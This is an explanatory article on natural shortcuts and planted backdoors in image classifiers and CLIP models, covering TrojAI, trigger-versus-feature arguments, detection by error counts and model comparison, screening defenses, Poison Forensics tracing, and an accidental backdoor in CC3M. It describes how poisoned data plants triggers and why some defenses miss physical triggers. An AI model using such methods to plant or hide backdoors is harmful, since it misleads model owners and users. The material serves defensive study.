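They began with the training images of one class, such as hummingbirds, and used a standard statistical method to find the main components of variation in the network's response to them. Each component tended to correspond to a group of similar pictures. One group showed hummingbirds at red feeders. A feeder was visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images, and part of one in another 15%.

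For each class, a person looked at ten components, each with five training images and a generated picture of what activated it most. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. After a second person checked the results, the researchers had 322 harmful features in 233 classes.

Neuhaus and colleagues then collected photos that contained the feature but not the class object. Four different ImageNet models classified photos of feeders as hummingbirds, including some that showed bees, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. Models also classified graffiti as "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves as "koala". Neuhaus and colleagues point out that test accuracy does not reveal this kind of error, so people will probably notice it only after deployment.

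A bandana backdoor causes the same kind of error. An engineer who finds that patterned cloth makes the model answer "Alice" has good reason to suspect an accidental correlation in the training data, since these are common.

The researchers also built a test set of 75 photos for each of 100 harmful features. They measured how often a model gave a photo of a hummingbird a higher hummingbird score than a photo of a feeder with no bird, and did the same for the other classes. The averages ranged from 63% for the model used in the search to 94% for the best model they list. These figures don't measure how often models misclassify feeders in ordinary use, because the test set includes only photos that at least two of four models had misclassified.

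### "Natural Trojans" and decoys in the TrojAI program

IARPA's TrojAI program, which began in 2020, paid research teams to detect backdoors, also known as Trojans, in finished models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) use the term "natural Trojans" for shortcuts that a model learns without an attacker in the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. They conclude that these shortcuts make the distinction between a flawed model and an attacked one less clear. They also recommend continuous monitoring for unusual behavior, but finding a shortcut this way may not reveal whether an attacker planted it.

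The program's evaluators ran into accidental activation when they planted text triggers in language models. Common phrases were harder for a reader to notice in the input than random words, but they were less specific triggers because people also used them without intending to set off the backdoor.

In a simulated driving task, a small vehicle had to reach a green target and avoid a red obstacle while several cubes moved around it. The vehicle behaved normally when the cubes moved at random, but when they followed or flanked it, the backdoor made it head for the obstacle. An observer who saw a single collision would have trouble connecting it with the cubes, because they are present whether or not the backdoor activates.

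### Whether the owner could prove an attack

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and kept the correct "cat" labels. The trained model tended to answer "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. Cat photos could easily include some hats even without an attack.

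The second example involves no attacker. Ordinary ImageNet training already makes a tennis ball work as a trigger, so adding one to a picture of something else can make the model answer "tennis ball". A detector that flags the hats because of their effect on the model should also flag the tennis balls.

The argument is strongest when the labels are correct. In the simplest bandana attack, the training data contain photos of Bob labeled "Alice". An owner who finds those photos can see that the labels are wrong, because the owner knows what Alice looks like. That knowledge is one of the assumptions that Khaddaj and colleagues consider necessary. The wrong labels still don't prove intent, since someone could have mislabeled the photos by accident.

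Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let *g*(*k*) be the model's average performance on images with a feature when *k* other training images contain that feature. The feature's strength is then the gain from one more example:

strength at *k* = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

To estimate these gains, they trained 100,000 models per experiment on random subsets of CIFAR-10. They then removed the images that their method scored highest, usually 10% of the data, and retrained. In eight tests with standard attacks, this raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 11–76% to 83–85%, close to the accuracy on clean images.

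If a natural feature were stronger than the planted one, the method would remove the natural one. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this because an attacker could use the stronger feature as a trigger. Whether the feature was planted may not matter to an owner who only wants a safe model. Neuhaus and colleagues offer a repair that also ignores where a shortcut came from and needs no retraining. It subtracts a harmful component's positive contribution from the class score. In the model they used for their search, this raised the average on the feeder-style test from 63% to 76% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. They tested the repair on natural shortcuts but not on planted backdoors.

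### Counting the wrong answers for each class

Total accuracy is a poor warning sign, but the errors may still form a pattern. In the invented service with 100,000 images a day, the backdoor fired 593 times. If each activation turned a right answer into a wrong one, accuracy would fall by

593 / 100,000 ≈ 0.6 percentage points

from 95.0% to 94.4%, for example. The drop would be smaller if the model would have misclassified some of those images anyway.

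Suppose the service has 100 classes with 1,000 images each, and the model makes 5,000 ordinary errors, spread evenly across the classes. Each class then receives about 50 misclassified images. The target class receives those 50 plus all 593 accidental activations.

| | Typical class | Target class |
|---|---|---|
| Images correctly given this answer | 950 | 950 |
| Images wrongly given this answer | 50 | 643 |
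| Share of these answers that are wrong | 5% | 40% |

The owner could see this by checking a random sample of 2,000 of the 100,000 images. The sample would contain about 112 errors, of which about 13 would be labeled as the target class, compared with one for a typical class.

The images would be even more informative. In the invented example, the real trigger causes 95 of the activations and lookalikes cause 400, so about 77% of the images wrongly assigned to the target would show a bandana or something like it. Anyone who compared those images would probably see what most of them had in common.

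A clean model's errors are spread unevenly across classes. It misclassifies pictures of feeders as hummingbirds, for example, and can wrongly assign hundreds of images to a class that resembles several others. A large excess of errors in one class is therefore a good reason to look at the images, but it doesn't prove there is a backdoor.

A narrow backdoor with a rare trigger would leave a much smaller excess. Even if errors fell on classes at random, the count for a class that averages 50 errors would typically vary by about √50, or 7. Among 100 classes, a few would be about 15 above the average by chance, so 20 accidental activations would be hard to spot even if the owner knew the correct label for every image. Narrow backdoors are also harder for existing detectors to find.

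### Missing labels and missing records

The owner of a deployed model usually doesn't know the right answers, but can still count how often the model gives each answer. In the example, the model would name the target 1,593 times a day instead of 1,000.

If the backdoored model had replaced a clean one, this 59% rise would appear on the day of the change. If the model had the backdoor from the start, the owner would have no earlier figure to compare and could attribute the 1,593 a day to the class being popular. The labeled test set gives a rough idea of how common each class should be, but class frequencies in real use often differ from it by more than 59%.

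Other records can replace some of the missing labels. A company can check the door's log against vacation dates or computer logins, which do not depend on the face recognizer. A service that sorts strangers' photos has no such records and would have to pay people to label a sample.

User reports also provide labels, but few of them. If people reported 1% of all errors, the service would receive about 56 reports a day. Six or seven would involve the target class, compared with one every two days for a typical class. The operator would see the pattern within a week if it grouped the reports by the model's answer, but might never see it if it handled each complaint separately.

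### Comparison with a second model

The owner can also run a second model on the same images and examine where the two models disagree, which requires no labels. Suppose the second model has no backdoor and makes 5,000 errors, independently of the first. For a typical class, there would be about 100 images where the suspect model predicted that class and the second model predicted another. The suspect model would be wrong on half of these and the second model on the other half. For the target class, there would be about 693 such images. The target would still stand out by a factor of seven, compared with 13 when the owner has the true labels.

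The comparison also filters out some natural shortcuts, because models trained on the same images tend to share them. The four models that classified feeders as hummingbirds, for example, would not disagree on those images. But two models trained on the same poisoned data could also share a backdoor, so the second model should be trained on data from a different source.

Some misidentifications result from the people involved rather than the poison, as when the target's everyday eyeglasses resemble the trigger. A clean recognizer might make the same mistake, and comparing the two models would then understate how often the suspect model wrongly gives the target's name.

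### Screening images as they arrive

Some defenses inspect each incoming image for signs of a trigger, so they could in principle flag accidental activations as well as attacks. Dao and colleagues tested four of them on one of their face-recognition backdoors, which succeeded 99.7% of the time without a defense.

| Defense | Photos with the trigger that it flagged | Photos without the trigger that it flagged |
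|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| Cognitive Distillation | 79.6% | 65.3% |
| IBD-PSC | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Frequency analysis | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Cognitive Distillation, which looks for the smallest part of an image that produces the same model output, was the only method that detected anything. At the false positive rate in the table, it would also flag about 65,000 of 100,000 harmless photos, far too many for a person to review.

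Dao and colleagues explain that these tools look for signs that a model has memorized a fixed pattern, while their backdoor responds to a real object whose appearance varies. Wenger and colleagues found that, in one late layer of the network, activity for clean photos and activity for photos with a physical trigger had correlations of 0.60 to 0.86, depending on the trigger. A defense that relies on large differences in activity between the two kinds of photo therefore has little to detect.

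### Tracing one error back to the training data

A model's owner can try to trace even one suspicious error to the training photos that caused it. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for doing this that requires the misclassified image, the model's wrong answer, the model itself and all of its training data.

The method sorts the training images into two clusters according to how they affect the model's weights. It then makes the model "unlearn" one cluster, by training it to give every answer equal probability on those images while it keeps its normal behavior on the rest. The cluster counts as innocent if

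loss for the wrong answer before unlearning ≥ loss for the wrong answer after unlearning

The method discards a cluster of images as harmless if the model gives the wrong answer at least as readily after unlearning it. Suppose a model wrongly calls a visitor "Alice" with 98% probability. If the probability is still 98% after the model unlearns one cluster, the method discards that cluster. If the probability drops to 3%, the cluster probably contains the cause. The method then divides the remaining images and repeats the test until it can discard nothing more.

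Shan and colleagues tested this method on Wenger and colleagues' face photos, with a pair of eyeglasses as the trigger and 10% of the training data poisoned. Across 1,000 misclassified photos, 99.5% of the images the method identified as poisoned were poisoned, and it found 97.1% of the poisoned images. Each trace took about two minutes. The poisoned photos it missed had little effect on the attack, since leaving them out of training lowered the attack success rate by only 0.08%.

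These tests started from an attacker's photo. A photo of an innocent person in the same eyeglasses should work about as well. A lookalike might work less well if the model is less sure of its answer. Shan and colleagues did not test this.

The method can also help separate backdoor errors from ordinary ones. With an ordinary error, unlearning either cluster should change the answer, so the method finds nothing to discard and stops. Shan and colleagues took 100 ordinary errors from each of five datasets, and the method attributed none of the 500 to poisoning. If those errors were independent, the false-alarm rate is probably below 0.6%. In the invented service, that would mean at most about 30 false alarms among the 5,000 ordinary errors.

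They picked those errors at random, however, so few of them may have come from one strong shortcut. If a clean model calls a feeder a hummingbird, unlearning the hummingbird pictures without feeders might not change that prediction. The method could then wrongly identify benign photos of hummingbirds at feeders as the poison. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could cause this problem deliberately, by crafting an error that implicates an innocent data supplier. They recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone acts on it.

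Tracing all 5,593 errors would take one system about a year and a half, since traces on ImageNet took well over two hours each. Counting the errors by predicted class makes the job manageable. Of the 643 images misclassified as the target class, 92% are backdoor activations, so the owner could trace ten of them and expect about nine to lead to the poisoned data.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to federated learning in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*. The server never sees the participants' images, so it saves copies of the model and the participants' updates at intervals during training. When someone later finds a misclassified input, the server uses these records to work out which participants caused the error. The 2024 version of the paper reports that Shan and colleagues' method works less well when the training data are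 unbalanced. A company's photos could easily be unbalanced, with hundreds of pictures of some employees and only a few of others.

All of these methods need a known error to start from, so they can't help an owner who gets no complaints from users and never checks a sample of answers.

### A backdoor that apparently nobody planted

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found what seems to be an accidental backdoor in CC3M, a widely used public dataset of captioned web images. They trained a CLIP model, which learns to match images with captions, on the 2.3 million image-caption pairs whose links still worked.

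Their detector looks for images that are unusually isolated in the model's internal representation. A simple version of its score is the average, over an image's *k* nearest neighbors, of

(distance from the image to its *k*-th nearest neighbor) / (distance from the neighbor to its own *k*-th nearest neighbor)

The detector compares images within random batches. It gives an image in a typical spot a score of about 1 and an isolated image a higher score. If 0.03% of a dataset shares an unusual feature, an image with that feature will be the only one in its batch of 1,024 about 74% of the time (0.9997¹⁰²³). Its nearest neighbors will then be unrelated images.

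The researchers found 798 similar pictures among the highest-scoring images, all with the same caption about a birthday cake with number-shaped candles. These pictures make up about 0.03% of the data, three times the share an attacker needs to plant a simple patch trigger in such a model.

To find out whether the model had learned a backdoor from them, they searched for a small pattern that would make it choose the cake caption for any image. The pattern they found worked on 92.38% of ImageNet test images. They repeated the search on a public model that another group had trained on a larger dataset, CC12M, and found a pattern that worked 98.92% of the time. Comparing the two models might not have revealed the backdoor, because both had learned it.

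A computer search can find an effective trigger even in a clean model. The search for face accessories found one in half of the clean networks. The cake result is more convincing because the researchers had spotted the repeated pictures first, and the patterns they recovered resembled the cake. But they tested computed patterns, not photographs of cakes, so the two percentages don't measure how often ordinary pictures would activate the backdoor by accident.

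Huang and colleagues found this backdoor by scanning the training data, not by investigating errors in use. Such errors might have been hard to notice, because the cake caption is correct for a photo of a birthday cake with number candles. The backdoor would cause a visible mistake only if the cake were a minor part of the picture, for example on a table behind a dog, and even then the caption would name something in the picture.
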